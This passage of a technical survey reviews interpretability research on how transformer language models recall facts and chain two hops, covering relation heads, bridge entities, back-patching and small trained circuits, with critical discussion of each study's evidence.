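In some heads, the relation is visible in the weights. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, examined GPT-2 small with 15 prompts about the capitals of 15 countries. Head 8 in layer 9, one of the two heads that mattered most, attends to the country and copies its name to the last position. When the researchers applied the head's value-output matrix to a country's vector, correct capitals also appeared among the top five tokens. Some capitals appeared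 even with the country's raw input vector.

Even with this head's output, "France" was still more probable than "Paris" at the last position after layer 9, and "Paris" overtook it only after the MLP in layer 10. To find out what the MLPs do, Lv and colleagues approximated the output of each one as a weighted sum of the head outputs in its layer, plus a constant vector. In layer 10, the constant vector pointed from countries towards capitals, with a cosine similarity of 0.946. They measured this within a plane, where a random direction would come that close about one time in ten, so it is weaker evidence than it seems. The constant vector is the same for every country, so it can favour capitals in general, but the preference for Paris over Rome must come from the heads' earlier outputs.

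The approximation also suggests that the MLP in layer 9 amplifies the country-to-capital head's output, but only by 8%. By the same calculation, the MLP cancels 64% of another head's output, so it seems to help mostly by weakening that competing output.

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, turned this kind of inspection into a general method called MAPS. For each head, they compute

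$$M = E\,W_{OV}\,U,$$

where $E$ contains the input vectors of all tokens and $U$ is the unembedding matrix. The entry for "France" and "Paris" indicates how strongly the head raises "Paris" when it attends to "France". A head counts as implementing a relation if the right answer is among its top 10 tokens for at least 15% of the known pairs (top 25 for Llama-3.1). Elhelo and Geva applied this to 20 relations in six models and found such heads mostly in the middle and upper layers.

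They then removed the heads with the highest scores for a relation. In Pythia 12B, this cut accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero, while removing the same number of random heads left it at 95%. Removing the heads for capitals did not harm other tasks. Removing the heads for a country's language cut accuracy on that relation from 100% to 8%. The procedure could remove up to 150 heads, so these results don't show that a few heads hold the relation. In Llama-3.1 the drops were often smaller, though still larger than both baselines for 9 of 11 relations.

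Between 20% and 36% of the heads that MAPS classified also suppress the answer to a relation. Such a head might make "Paris" less likely when it attends to "France". This shows that trained heads can act against particular answers, as filter heads do. But MAPS examines only what a head writes, not its queries and keys, so it can't show whether these heads activate only for certain relations.

*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) traced which heads contributed to 160 facts at 40 points in the training of OLMo-7B and in the finished model. Heads that contributed only to answers for particular relations increased from 8 to 78, and heads tied to individual facts increased from 11 to 99. The fact-specific heads changed the most, and even at the last of the 40 points their overlap with those in the finished model was only 0.2. That point came after 838 billion of about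 2.7 trillion tokens, so most of training was still to come. The study identified heads by tracing their contributions, without removing any of them.

For people's names, the right answer was often among OLMo's ten best guesses before it became the top guess. This fits *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, which proves that during training a simplified model first learns to predict from the relation alone and only later uses the subject too. Relation heads may be left over from that early stage.

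### What ablation would reveal

Deletion, addition and MLP selection can all rank the right answer first, but removing a component should have different effects under each mechanism. The example here is the question about Ada's spouse.

| Mechanism | Component removed | Carl's own score | Who catches up with Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion by attention | an active filter head | stays the same | some of Ada's other answers |
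| Addition | relation heads and MLPs | falls | other facts about Ada |
| Addition | subject heads | falls | other typical spouses |
| MLP selection | the selecting MLP | falls | all of Ada's other answers |

In the hand-built circuit with four relations, removing the active head in the first filter layer would leave Carl's score unchanged but tied with that of Mira, Ada's teacher, because the second layer deletes only Ruth and Hugo. The other mechanisms raise the right answer's score directly, so a similar removal there should lower that score.

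Accuracy alone can't separate these cases. The collapse on capitals in Pythia 12B is consistent with the removed heads writing the answer, which is the role MAPS selected them for, but removing filter heads would also reduce accuracy. Telling the cases apart would require recording the right answer's score separately from the scores of the subject's other answers. Backup heads may also hide part of the effect of removing heads.

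Chughtai and colleagues found evidence against deletion, at least for the heads they tested. They patched in the top relation heads' outputs from prompts about other subjects and found no drop in performance on average, which indicates that these heads do not depend on the subject. A filter head would depend on the subject, because its output is the negative of that subject's wrong answers. In a prompt about Ada, an output patched in from a prompt about Bea would subtract Bea's wrong answers and leave Ada's in place.

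Addition and MLP selection are harder to tell apart, because a pretrained model can use both. Removing the subject heads should leave the relation's contribution unchanged under addition, but should change what a selecting MLP writes, because its output depends on the answers those heads bring. This test would work best on questions with answers of the same kind, such as Ada's mother and her spouse, because the relation's typical answers could not then decide between them.

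## Two hops inside a pretrained model's forward pass

A large pretrained model learns its facts from ordinary text, which may also contain the answers to many two-hop questions, so a right answer doesn't show that the model chained two facts. Researchers have therefore looked for the bridge entity inside the forward pass and tested whether later layers use it. They have found that models sometimes chain stored facts, but they disagree about how often, and about why chaining fails.

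### Recalling the bridge entity and using it

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested the two hops separately in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They built 45,595 prompts from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and sorted them into 52 types, such as "mother of song's singer". In the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

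The test for the first hop applies the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and records the log probability of the first token of Wonder's name. It then repeats the measurement with either the song changed ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or the relation changed ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"), so that the prompt no longer describes Wonder. If the model did not recall Wonder, the original prompt would give the higher log probability only about half the time.

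The test for the second hop asks whether stronger recall of Wonder brings the model's answer closer to what it says about his mother when asked directly. Let $p_2$ be the output probabilities for the two-hop prompt and $p_1$ those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Their consistency is

$$C = -\tfrac12 H(p_2, p_1) - \tfrac12 H(p_1, p_2),$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy, so $C$ is higher when the two sets of probabilities are more alike. Yang and colleagues moved the vector $x$ at one layer in the direction that raises the recall score fastest,

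$$\hat{x}(\alpha) = x + \alpha\,\nabla_x \text{Recall}(x),$$

and checked whether $C$ began to rise as $\alpha$ increased from zero. In a model with random weights, it rose half the time.

| Share of prompts that pass, at the best layer | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, subject swapped | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| First hop, relation swapped | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Second hop | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

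As the models grow, the evidence for the first hop gets stronger but the evidence for the second does not. Yang and colleagues connect this with an earlier finding that, as models get larger, they improve faster on single facts than on combinations of them.

The second test may also miss real second hops. It changes the vector at only one layer and position, but the model may already have moved information about the bridge entity elsewhere. The change also makes "Stevie" more likely when the vector is converted directly into output probabilities, but the layers that look up his mother may use a different representation of him. Yang and colleagues therefore think their results may be a lower bound. But the test is also lenient, because it records only the direction of the change in consistency and so counts even a tiny improvement as a success.

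In the first test, the 7B model's figure of 0.71 comes from the last layer, where the logit lens simply shows the model's prediction for the next word. A high score there means that "Stevie" has become a likelier continuation of the phrase, but no layers remain to look up his mother. The peak for swapped relations came in layer 20 of 32, which leaves later layers for a second hop.

Both tests succeeded on at most 46% of prompts in the 7B model with swapped subjects and 38% with swapped relations, compared with 25% by chance. But two independent tests with success rates of 71% and 64% would both succeed about 45% of the time, so the combined figure adds little evidence that the two hops belong to one process.

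Some types of question gave much stronger results. Yang and colleagues counted a type as strong evidence if both tests succeeded for more than 64% of its prompts, the square of 80%. With swapped subjects, 12 of the 52 types passed in the 70B model, but only 3 did in the 13B model. One type that passed at every size asks for the national anthem of a country described indirectly in the prompt. These counts use a looser threshold than the paper's abstract, which mentions types where the model uses the pathway for more than 80% of prompts.

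### Where the two hops happen

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers where each entity first appears. They built 82,020 questions, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To screen out shortcuts, they removed every question that a model still answered correctly without the song ("The spouse of the performer is") or without the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"). The final samples contained 172 to 656 correct answers per model, and 202 to 595 failures in which the model gave both facts correctly when prompted for each separately.

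The researchers applied Patchscopes at the last token of the first hop, "Imagine" in this example, and at the last token of the prompt. They counted an entity as present if any of three generated descriptions named it. For questions the models answered correctly, the table shows how often Patchscopes found the entity and the average layer where it first did.

| Model (layers) | Bridge at end of first hop | Bridge at last token | Answer at last token |
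|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 56%, layer 8.9 | 41%, layer 15.3 | 73%, layer 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 49%, layer 7.7 | 34%, layer 18.2 | 71%, layer 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 46%, layer 8.9 | 37%, layer 14.3 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 63%, layer 27.1 | 46%, layer 35.2 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75%, layer 5.4 | 75%, layer 11.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73%, layer 5.0 | 66%, layer 12.2 | 77%, layer 13.5 |

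In all six models, Lennon appears at "Imagine" before Ono appears at the last token. Biran and colleagues conclude that the early layers resolve the first hop, the middle layers carry the result to the last token, and later layers resolve the second hop. To test the middle step, they blocked attention from the end of the first hop to the last token, seven layers at a time, and searched for the bridge entity at the last token. At least one of their three methods detected a transfer in 78–97% of the correct cases.

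The order is less consistent at the last token. In three of the six models, including Llama 3 70B, Ono appears there before Lennon on average. The averages cover different sets of questions, so they may not reflect the order within any one question. Alternatively, part of the second lookup may happen at "Imagine". In these prompts "spouse" comes before the song, so the vector at "Imagine" can contain information about both relations. Once that vector represents Lennon, later MLPs could add facts about him, as they do for the subjects of one-hop questions. An attention head could then carry Ono to the last token without Lennon ever appearing there.

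Some early appearances of the bridge entity may also come from the decoding run, which could itself retrieve the fact that Lennon performed the song.

The "too late" in the paper's title refers to the failures, in which Patchscopes generally found the bridge entity at a later layer than in correct answers. In Llama 3 8B, the average layer was 11.9 for failures and 8.9 for correct answers. But the difference was only 0.2 layers in Llama 2 7B, and in two other models the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failures. These averages alone are weak evidence that lateness causes the errors.

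### Moving a late vector back

To test the explanation, Biran and colleagues introduced back-patching. They ran the model on a question, saved the vector at one position in a later layer, and inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer while rerunning the same question. The layers in between processed the vector a second time. The researchers tried this at the end of the first hop and at the last token.

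| Model | Failures repaired, end of first hop | Failures repaired, last token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 66%" is the highest of these twelve results. Each result counts a failure as repaired if any choice of later and earlier layer produces the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, and one with 80 layers has 3,160. The researchers can identify the successful pair only because they already know the answer, and Biran and colleagues say that back-patching is not a practical method for answering questions.

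Trying so many pairs also makes lucky hits more likely. If each of 496 patches had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by accident, at least one would succeed for 39% of questions. The patches are far from independent, so this calculation only illustrates how much picking the best patch for each question can inflate the repair rate. A useful baseline would be the repair rate for the same number of random changes of similar size.

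Chance is unlikely to explain everything, though, because the successful pairs form a pattern. In Llama 2 13B, patches at the end of the first hop worked best when the vector came from the lower layers, where the model resolves the bridge entity. At the last token, patches worked best when the vector came from the upper layers and was inserted in the lower ones.

Biran and colleagues interpret the repairs as evidence about where the model stores its facts. If only the earlier layers can retrieve Lennon's wife, a model that identifies Lennon in a later layer can't look her up, and moving his vector back gives the earlier layers the input they need. Unlike the key-value construction, a trained model may have second copies of only some of its facts.

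Back-patching alone can't confirm this explanation, because it also gives the model more computation. Moving a vector from layer 20 to layer 8 adds 12 layers of processing. The extra layers could help even a model that stored every fact in every layer but ran out of layers before finishing the calculation. Biran and colleagues mention both possibilities.

In an earlier repair, *Memory Injections* (Sakarvadia et al., 2023) inserted a representation of the bridge entity into the model's computation while it processed the question. If the answer improves, the model had the second fact but had probably not recalled the bridge entity well enough to use it. The researcher must know the bridge entity in advance to use this method, whereas back-patching uses only vectors the model has already produced.

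### When the bridge entity competes with the answer

The prompts in *Hopping Too Late* put the relations before the subject. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) studied the opposite order, as in "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the bridge entity is Maria and the answer is Leopold. They attribute the failures to the model retrieving Maria late and then giving her as the answer.

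They traced this with a method called logit flow. It splits the outputs of attention and MLP layers into small components and measures how much each one raises the log probability of the model's prediction $s$. For a component $v$ added to a vector $h$, the score is

$$\log p(s \mid h+v) - \log p(s \mid h).$$

Components in early layers can raise the prediction indirectly by activating later components that raise it directly, so the method also measures how strongly each early MLP component activates the 300 most important attention components.

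Yu and colleagues found four stages in how Llama 2 7B answers 889 one-hop questions. For a question about Mozart's mother, the first two stages occur at his name and match what Geva and colleagues found at the subject. In the third, MLPs at "mother" and at the last token combine Mozart's features with the relation. In the fourth, attention and MLPs produce "Maria". The vector at Mozart's name hardly favours Maria over his father Leopold, but the difference between the two grows sharply at the relation and the last token from about layers 19–20. Mozart's vector therefore seems to hold facts for several relations at once, as an answer stack does, and the model selects among them later.

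A token cannot attend to later tokens, so the vector at "mother" in the two-hop question is identical to the one in "Mozart's mother is". The upper layers turn that vector into a prediction of "Maria". If the last token attends to it at layer 28, only the last few layers can use it to find Maria's spouse. Those layers raise the score of "Leopold", but the vector they receive raises the score of "Maria" even more.

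Yu and colleagues examined 568 questions in which the subject, bridge entity and answer were all people. The correct answer ranked above two wrong candidates in 52.3% of them. The bridge entity ranked first in 42.4%, and the result of applying the second relation directly to the subject, such as Mozart's own spouse, ranked first in 5.3%. The comparison included only these three candidates, so the percentages do not measure the model's overall accuracy.

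Activation patching also linked the errors to the first relation word. In Llama 2 7B, that position accounted for 1.66% of the measured effect when the model answered correctly and 5.43% when it gave the bridge entity. The figures were 4.98% and 18% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 11.23% and 21.52% for Llama 3.2 3B.

Yu and colleagues agree with Biran and colleagues that the first hop can come too late, and differ on why the second hop then fails. They find that the upper layers also contain facts that could complete the second hop, but few layers remain to strengthen the answer before the model outputs the bridge entity. In the example from the first section, the model would output "Carl" because it has identified Carl and is already set to output his name.

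Their remedy, back attention, lets a lower layer read what higher layers computed in a first pass. For lower-layer vectors $h_s$ and higher-layer vectors $h_t$, it computes

$$B = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{h_sW_Q(h_tW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d'}}\right)h_tW_VW_O.$$

The model adds $B$ to the lower layer and runs the following layers again. In the Mozart example, the trained module brought vectors from layers 27–30 at "mother" to layer 6 at the last token, so most of the network could process the bridge entity again. Yu and colleagues estimate that this takes about 1.8 times as much computation per token.

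Yu and colleagues added a trained back-attention module to five models, which raised their accuracy on a selection of the questions from *Hopping Too Late* from 4–12% to 35–48%. But the original models they compared against had no training on the task. The module could have learned the form of the answers, or which answers are common, as well as how to recover the bridge entity. Comparing it with an equally large module that reads only from the same layer would separate these effects.

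Their smaller experiment is a fairer comparison because all the models were trained from scratch on the same sums of two or three numbers. An ordinary one-layer transformer reached 83.8%, one with back attention 93.8%, and a two-layer transformer 92.5%. Reusing a layer can therefore give much of the benefit of adding a second one, at least for addition.

### Changing Texas to California

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) provided more specific causal evidence in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by changing the bridge entity. They prompted Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They split the model's activations into features, which are patterns that tend to represent recognisable concepts, and traced how these features influence one another.

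Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. A memorised link from Dallas to Austin cannot explain this, so the later computation must have been able to use the features for the state.

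The same analysis found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. Both routes can contribute to one answer, so finding the bridge entity doesn't show that the model depends on it alone. The analysis also examines only one prompt in detail, so it doesn't establish how common this kind of chaining is.

These feature diagrams don't show why attention heads move information from one token to another, because the method treated each head's attention pattern as fixed and traced only what passed through it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains the attention patterns too. If the vectors at the query and key positions are both sums of features, the attention score before the softmax is a sum of contributions from pairs of features, one from each position. Researchers can then see which pairs make a head attend.

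Kamath and colleagues applied this method to induction, antonyms, multiple-choice questions and judgements of whether a statement is correct. None of these tasks chains two stored facts, so the results do not show which features lead a head to retrieve Texas, although the method could be used to find them.

Kamath and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers whether a banana is yellow. They found that some attention heads responded when "banana" and "yellow" matched, while others responded to a mismatch such as "banana" and "red". Changing the yellow features to red ones in the input to these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". They found no clear evidence that the model first recalled the colour of bananas and then compared it with the colour in the question, which shows why researchers should test intermediate steps that seem obvious.

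### Answers that appear before the bridge

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, challenge the idea that models resolve hops in order through their layers. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, using only two- to four-hop questions for which the model answered both the full question and each hop correctly. Sometimes they could decode the final answer at an earlier layer than the bridge entity, which they call layer-order inversion.

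For two-hop questions in GPT-J, the answer first appeared at the subject's last token at an average layer of 3.81, and the bridge entity at an average layer of 4.35. But Patchscopes often produces unreliable text from early layers, including common countries or cities that happen to match an entity in the chain. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the 90% of outputs least similar to the question.

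| GPT-J, two hops, subject's last token | Bridge entity | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 4.35 | 3.81 |
| Filtered across the dataset | 5.27 | 5.55 |
| Filtered within each question | 4.91 | 4.86 |

One filter reverses the order and the other almost removes the difference, so these averages are weak evidence that GPT-J computes the answer first. Liu and colleagues base their main argument on another comparison, between the answer at the question's last token and the first bridge entity at the subject. On that measure, the answer to a two-hop question does not appear before the bridge entity on average in either model. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity appears at layer 4.61 and the answer at layer 10.11, the same order as in *Hopping Too Late*.

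On average, the first bridge entity appears before the answer except in Llama 3's four-hop questions, where the answer appears at layer 4.24 and the bridge entity at layer 5.61. This reversal remains under both filters, although one narrows the gap to less than 0.2 layers. The reversal is more common in individual questions than in the averages. When Patchscopes found both entities in Llama 3, the answer came first in 37% of two-hop, 46% of three-hop and 70% of four-hop questions.

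Liu and colleagues propose that models recall facts in two ways. "Vertical" recall builds on earlier results from layer to layer, so Lennon can lead to Ono. "Horizontal" recall uses the words read so far in the question to suggest an entity later in the chain directly. Attention in the deeper layers then extracts the most relevant information. On this view, a step-by-step chain is only the most likely of several routes, and a model may fail because it recalls too little or extracts the wrong part of what it recalled.

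The order in which entities become decodable does not establish which route the model used. An early answer may be a guess that later layers don't use, and a bridge entity may affect the computation before Patchscopes can decode it. The "first layer" also depends on a single successful decoding among many attempts, so accidental matches, which are most likely when the answer is a common name, shift it earlier.

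Liu and colleagues partly addressed this problem with a causal test. They added noise to the subject's input vector, saved the resulting activations, and inserted them one at a time into an otherwise normal run. In GPT-J, changing early activations near the end of the question reduced the probability of the right answer more than changing those at the subject. The late positions mattered much less in Llama 3 8B, the model with the clearest inversion in four-hop questions, so it seems to depend less on early signals at the end of the question.

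Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, applied the logit lens to two-hop recall and found two patterns. Sometimes the bridge entity becomes visible as the model computes the answer, and sometimes the model reaches the answer with no detectable sign of it. The second, direct pattern is more common when a linear map can take the subject's input vector to the answer's vector.

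Such a map would let the network treat a whole chain as a single relation. If Ada's vector already encodes her spouse's mother in a simple form, looking up Carl is less necessary. This resembles the tree construction. But the logit lens can miss a bridge entity, so failing to see one only suggests that the network skipped that step. Replacing the bridge entity, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas, gives stronger evidence of whether the network uses it.

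### Attention heads that carry the bridge

If the model resolves the first hop, attention heads usually have to move the result to the last token. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, searched for these heads in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They wrote two-hop questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, and kept only those for which the model knew both facts in that language and answered neither of two shortcut prompts correctly.

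They measured each head's importance under three conditions, using the gradient of the model's error with respect to the strength of the head's output. For the question about Ada, the conditions would be as follows.

- The first-hop question asks for Ada's spouse.
- The two-hop question asks for the mother of Ada's spouse.
- The second-hop question asks for Carl's mother and so supplies the bridge entity.

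A head that carries an inferred bridge entity should matter in the first two conditions but less in the third. After putting the importance scores $I$ on a common scale, written $z$, Kim and colleagues ranked the heads by

$$z(I_{\text{first}}) + z(I_{\text{two-hop}}) - z(I_{\text{second}}).$$

The formula also gives a high score to a head that only looks up Ada's spouse, because the first two questions both need that fact. The contrast changes the ranking only slightly. The score for the two-hop condition alone has a rank correlation of 0.962 with the full score, so the highest-ranked heads are mostly those that matter in two-hop questions for any reason.

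Kim and colleagues then separated the heads that ranked highly in all five languages from those specific to one. They kept a head only if replacing its output with an average value made the right answer less likely. This left 70 general heads in Llama and 42 in Qwen, out of 5,120 in each model. Language-specific heads also had to pass a Patchscopes test, which left 8 to 31 per language in Llama and 28 to 87 in Qwen.

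The Patchscopes test is weaker than it sounds. It decodes the whole vector at the head's layer, not the head's own output, so another component may have written the bridge entity there. It also required only one success in several trials.

The language-specific sets had little overlap. Their average Jaccard similarity, which is the number of heads two sets share divided by the number of distinct heads across both, was 0.017 in Llama and 0.057 in Qwen. The selection procedure contributed to this result because it first removed every head that ranked highly in all five languages. Heads shared by two, three or four languages could still have remained, but few did.

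Across the four languages other than English, removing the general heads together raised the negative log probability of the right answer by 1.68–2.07 in Llama and 0.84–1.15 in Qwen. This was 39 to 89 times the effect of removing the same number of random heads from the same layers. For Llama's Korean questions, it means the right answer's typical probability fell from about 49% to 6%. Removing the language-specific heads had smaller effects, of 0.08–0.33 in Llama and 0.50–0.93 in Qwen.

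These results show that the selected heads matter for two-hop answers, but not that they specifically carry the bridge entity, because the selection favoured heads whose removal harms the answer. A more informative comparison would use heads that are equally important for one-hop questions and measure the damage to both kinds of question. The ranking also doesn't use attention patterns, so it can't show that a head reads the bridge entity from the end of the first hop.

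Kim and colleagues also tried to repair failures by doubling the output of the general heads on questions that a model answered correctly in English but not in another language.

| Language | Failures repaired in Llama | Failures repaired in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 41.0% | 23.0% |
| Chinese | 51.5% | 31.7% |
| Japanese | 51.7% | 12.0% |
| Spanish | 36.9% | 34.8% |

Doubling random heads repaired 10.2% of these failures in Llama and 5.4% in Qwen. These figures come from applying the same intervention to every question, whereas the back-patching results depend on finding the best patch for each one. But these questions may be easier than most the model fails, since it can already answer them in English. When Kim and colleagues doubled the language-specific heads on all failures in a language, they repaired only 5–17%. Strengthening the heads' outputs also makes some previously correct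 answers wrong, and this damage grows with the size of the change.

The heads' outputs differed in size by only about 1% between successful and failed runs, so the repairs do not necessarily mean that the heads' signal had been too weak. In the failed runs, the heads may have written the wrong information, or the right information but not strongly enough to overcome a competing answer. Distinguishing these cases would require comparing the content of the heads' outputs in the two kinds of run.

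## Two hops over facts given in the prompt

A prompt can state both facts, for example that Ada's spouse is Carl and that Carl's mother is Dora. The model then doesn't need to recall facts from its weights and only has to follow the links between tokens, which it does through attention. Several pretrained models do this badly when the prompt also contains other chains, even though it seems easier than chaining stored facts.

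### What distracting chains do to pretrained models

In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo and colleagues built prompts from six sentence patterns, such as "Ada lives in Zorvath. People in Zorvath speak Dutch. Therefore, Ada speaks". The names of places and species were mostly invented, so stored knowledge was little help. Llama 2 7B could complete prompts that contained a single chain. When the prompt included a second chain, such as "Bea lives in Kryo. People in Kryo speak Thai", the probability of the right answer fell by half, and the drop was similar for all the topics.

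A model that guessed between "Dutch" and "Thai" would show the same drop. With up to five chains in the prompt, Llama 2 7B gave the right ending about the same probability as each wrong one. This also casts doubt on its success with a single chain, because that prompt has only one possible ending and a model can guess it without following any link.

The guessing account fits some newer models less well. With one distracting chain, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and OLMo-7B behaved much like Llama 2. With more distractors, the right answer became less likely in OLMo, as it would under uniform guessing, but more likely in Llama 3.1 and Qwen.

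Brief fine-tuning fixed the failure in Llama 2 7B. Guo and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 prompts, each with one relevant chain and one distractor, for 1,000 steps of four prompts each. The model then gave the right answer a high probability even with five chains in the prompt. Guo and colleagues had predicted this from a much smaller transformer, whose workings they could examine in full.

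### A three-layer circuit that follows the links

The small transformer has three layers with one attention head each. Its prompts contain a start token, five two-hop chains and a query. Each chain has two premises, and each premise is a pair of tokens with no relation word. The first links a source to a bridge entity, and the second links that bridge to an end. Premises from different chains may interleave, but a chain's first premise always comes before its second. The entities come from a vocabulary of 30 tokens and change with every prompt, so the network can't memorise the links. The query repeats one of the five sources, and the correct output is the end of its chain.

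A prompt with only two chains is enough to show how the trained network works:

> start, Ada Carl, Bea Ivan, Ivan Olga, Carl Dora, Ada

The correct output is "Dora". (The commas are only for readability.)

| Layer | Position that changes | Token it attends to | What it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the second token of each pair | the first token of the pair | a record of that token |
| 2 | the final "Ada" | the "Carl" with a record of "Ada" | "Carl" |
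| 3 | the final "Ada" | the "Dora" with a record of "Carl" | "Dora" |

Layer 1 has to use positions to find the pairs. A head that always copied the previous token would also give "Bea" a record of "Carl", because "Bea" comes directly after the first "Carl". Layer 3 would then find two matches for "Carl" and could return "Bea".

Guo and colleagues call this a sequential query. Skipping every MLP left the network's accuracy almost unchanged, so attention does nearly all the work.

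Another method would also take three layers. In layer 2, the "Dora" token could use its record of "Carl" to attend to the first "Carl" and copy the record of "Ada" from there. In layer 3, the final "Ada" could then attend directly to "Dora". This is the two-hop version of the construction that needs fewer layers for long chains, but the trained network did not use it.

The fine-tuned Llama 2 may not use a sequential query either. A sequential query and the alternative method both work for any number of distractors, so the model's success with five chains does not distinguish between them, although Guo and colleagues treat it as a sign of a sequential query. Settling the question would require examining the fine-tuned model's internals.

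### How the small network guesses at first

Over about the first 400 training steps, the small network also learns to guess, giving all five end entities roughly equal probability. Around step 800, its accuracy rises abruptly and soon approaches 100%.

To guess among the end entities, the network has to distinguish them from the bridge entities. Each bridge entity appears as the second token of one pair and the first token of another, while an end entity appears only as a second token. The network uses this difference in two steps.

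1. In layer 2, the second token of each pair attends equally to all earlier first tokens and collects a mixture of them.
2. In layer 3, the query attends equally to all the second tokens. Each one raises its own score and lowers the scores of the tokens in its mixture.

In the example, "Carl", "Ivan", "Olga" and "Dora" each raise their own score. "Olga" and "Dora" lower the score of "Ivan", and "Dora" lowers that of "Carl". This leaves "Olga" and "Dora" as the leading candidates, and nothing in the calculation favours one over the other.

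The cancellation is probably only approximate. At step 400, the value the head reads from an end token raised that token's own score by 7.14 but lowered the scores of earlier bridge entities by only 1.55. If bridge entities raise their own scores by a similar amount, it would take several later tokens to cancel one such increase.

According to the paper's main text, layer 1 already copies the first token of each pair to the second at this stage, but according to the appendix, its attention is spread evenly over all earlier tokens at step 400. The appendix's version is plausible because guessing doesn't require exact copying. If it is right, all three steps of the sequential query still had to develop.

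### Why the change is abrupt

Guo and colleagues tested their account with a model that has only three trainable numbers, one for each step of the sequential query. The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly the second token of a pair attends to the first, $\beta$ how strongly the query matches the bridge entity, and $\gamma$ how strongly the bridge entity matches the end. If one token has attention score $u$ and $M$ others have a score of zero, the first token's share of attention is

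$$S(u, M) = \frac{e^u}{e^u + M}.$$

The three steps then have strengths

$$w_1 = S(\alpha, N), \qquad w_2 = S(\beta w_1, 2N), \qquad w_3 = S(\gamma w_1 w_2, 2N),$$

and the loss is $-\log S(30\,w_3, V)$, where $N$ is the prompt length and $V$ the vocabulary size.

The effects of the steps multiply, so strengthening one helps little while the others are weak. With $N = 23$ and all three numbers at zero, $w_1$ is about 0.042 and $w_2$ is about 0.021. Raising $\gamma$ by 1 then adds less than 0.001 to the score in the last step. As the first two steps grow stronger, the same increase in $\gamma$ has a much larger effect, and all three numbers rise together.

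In the simulation, the loss stayed flat for about 1,000 steps and then fell suddenly. Guo and colleagues had expected no early phase of gradual improvement after removing the guessing mechanism.

The simulation shows that a chain of three dependent steps is enough to produce a sudden change. It is weaker evidence about the transformer itself, because it assumes the circuit it is meant to explain. The evidence that the transformer uses this circuit comes mainly from attention maps and logit-lens readings of the heads' outputs. Guo and colleagues did not report patching the heads, but when a network has one head per layer and that head attends almost entirely to one token, information has few other routes.

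### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, found a similar circuit that works in the opposite direction. Each prompt lists the 15 edges of a random binary tree, followed by a goal leaf and the root. The transformer must write the path from the root to the goal one node at a time, but to choose the first branch it must identify which one leads to the goal.

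The network has 1.2 million parameters and six layers with one head each. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the entire path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

Suppose that the path is R → A → B → G, where R is the root and G the goal.

1. In layer 1, every child node receives a record of its parent. The last position receives G.
2. In layer 2, the last position finds the edge that ends in G and copies the parent, B.
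3. Layer 3 does the same for B and copies A.
4. Layer 4 copies R. The last position now has the whole path, and the model can write A.

Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads that climb the tree deduction heads. A deduction head finds a token by its identity and copies its record, whereas a head in the sequential query finds a token by its record and copies the token itself. Working backwards through a tree avoids the choice between branches that a search from the root would involve, because every node except the root has exactly one parent.

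Brinkmann and colleagues tested this with causal scrubbing, which replaces a component's output with its output on another input, chosen so that both outputs should contain the same information if the hypothesis is right. For example, the head in layer 4 should write the node three edges above the goal, so they swapped in its output from a different tree with the same node in that position. If the hypothesis is right, the swap should not reduce the model's performance. For paths of up to five edges, swapping the heads' outputs preserved nearly all of the performance. This is stronger causal evidence than Guo and colleagues have for their circuit, although the analysis covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves towards the root.

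### When the path is too long

In a six-layer model, the last position can climb at most five edges because layer 1 only prepares the records. The model uses two other methods for longer paths.

The first is to climb from several places at once. The model uses positions it doesn't otherwise need, such as those of commas, as working memory. Brinkmann and colleagues call these register tokens. Each one climbs from some node while the last position climbs from the goal. If the last position has reached B and a register token has stored the path from B up to A, the last position can copy that path in one step.

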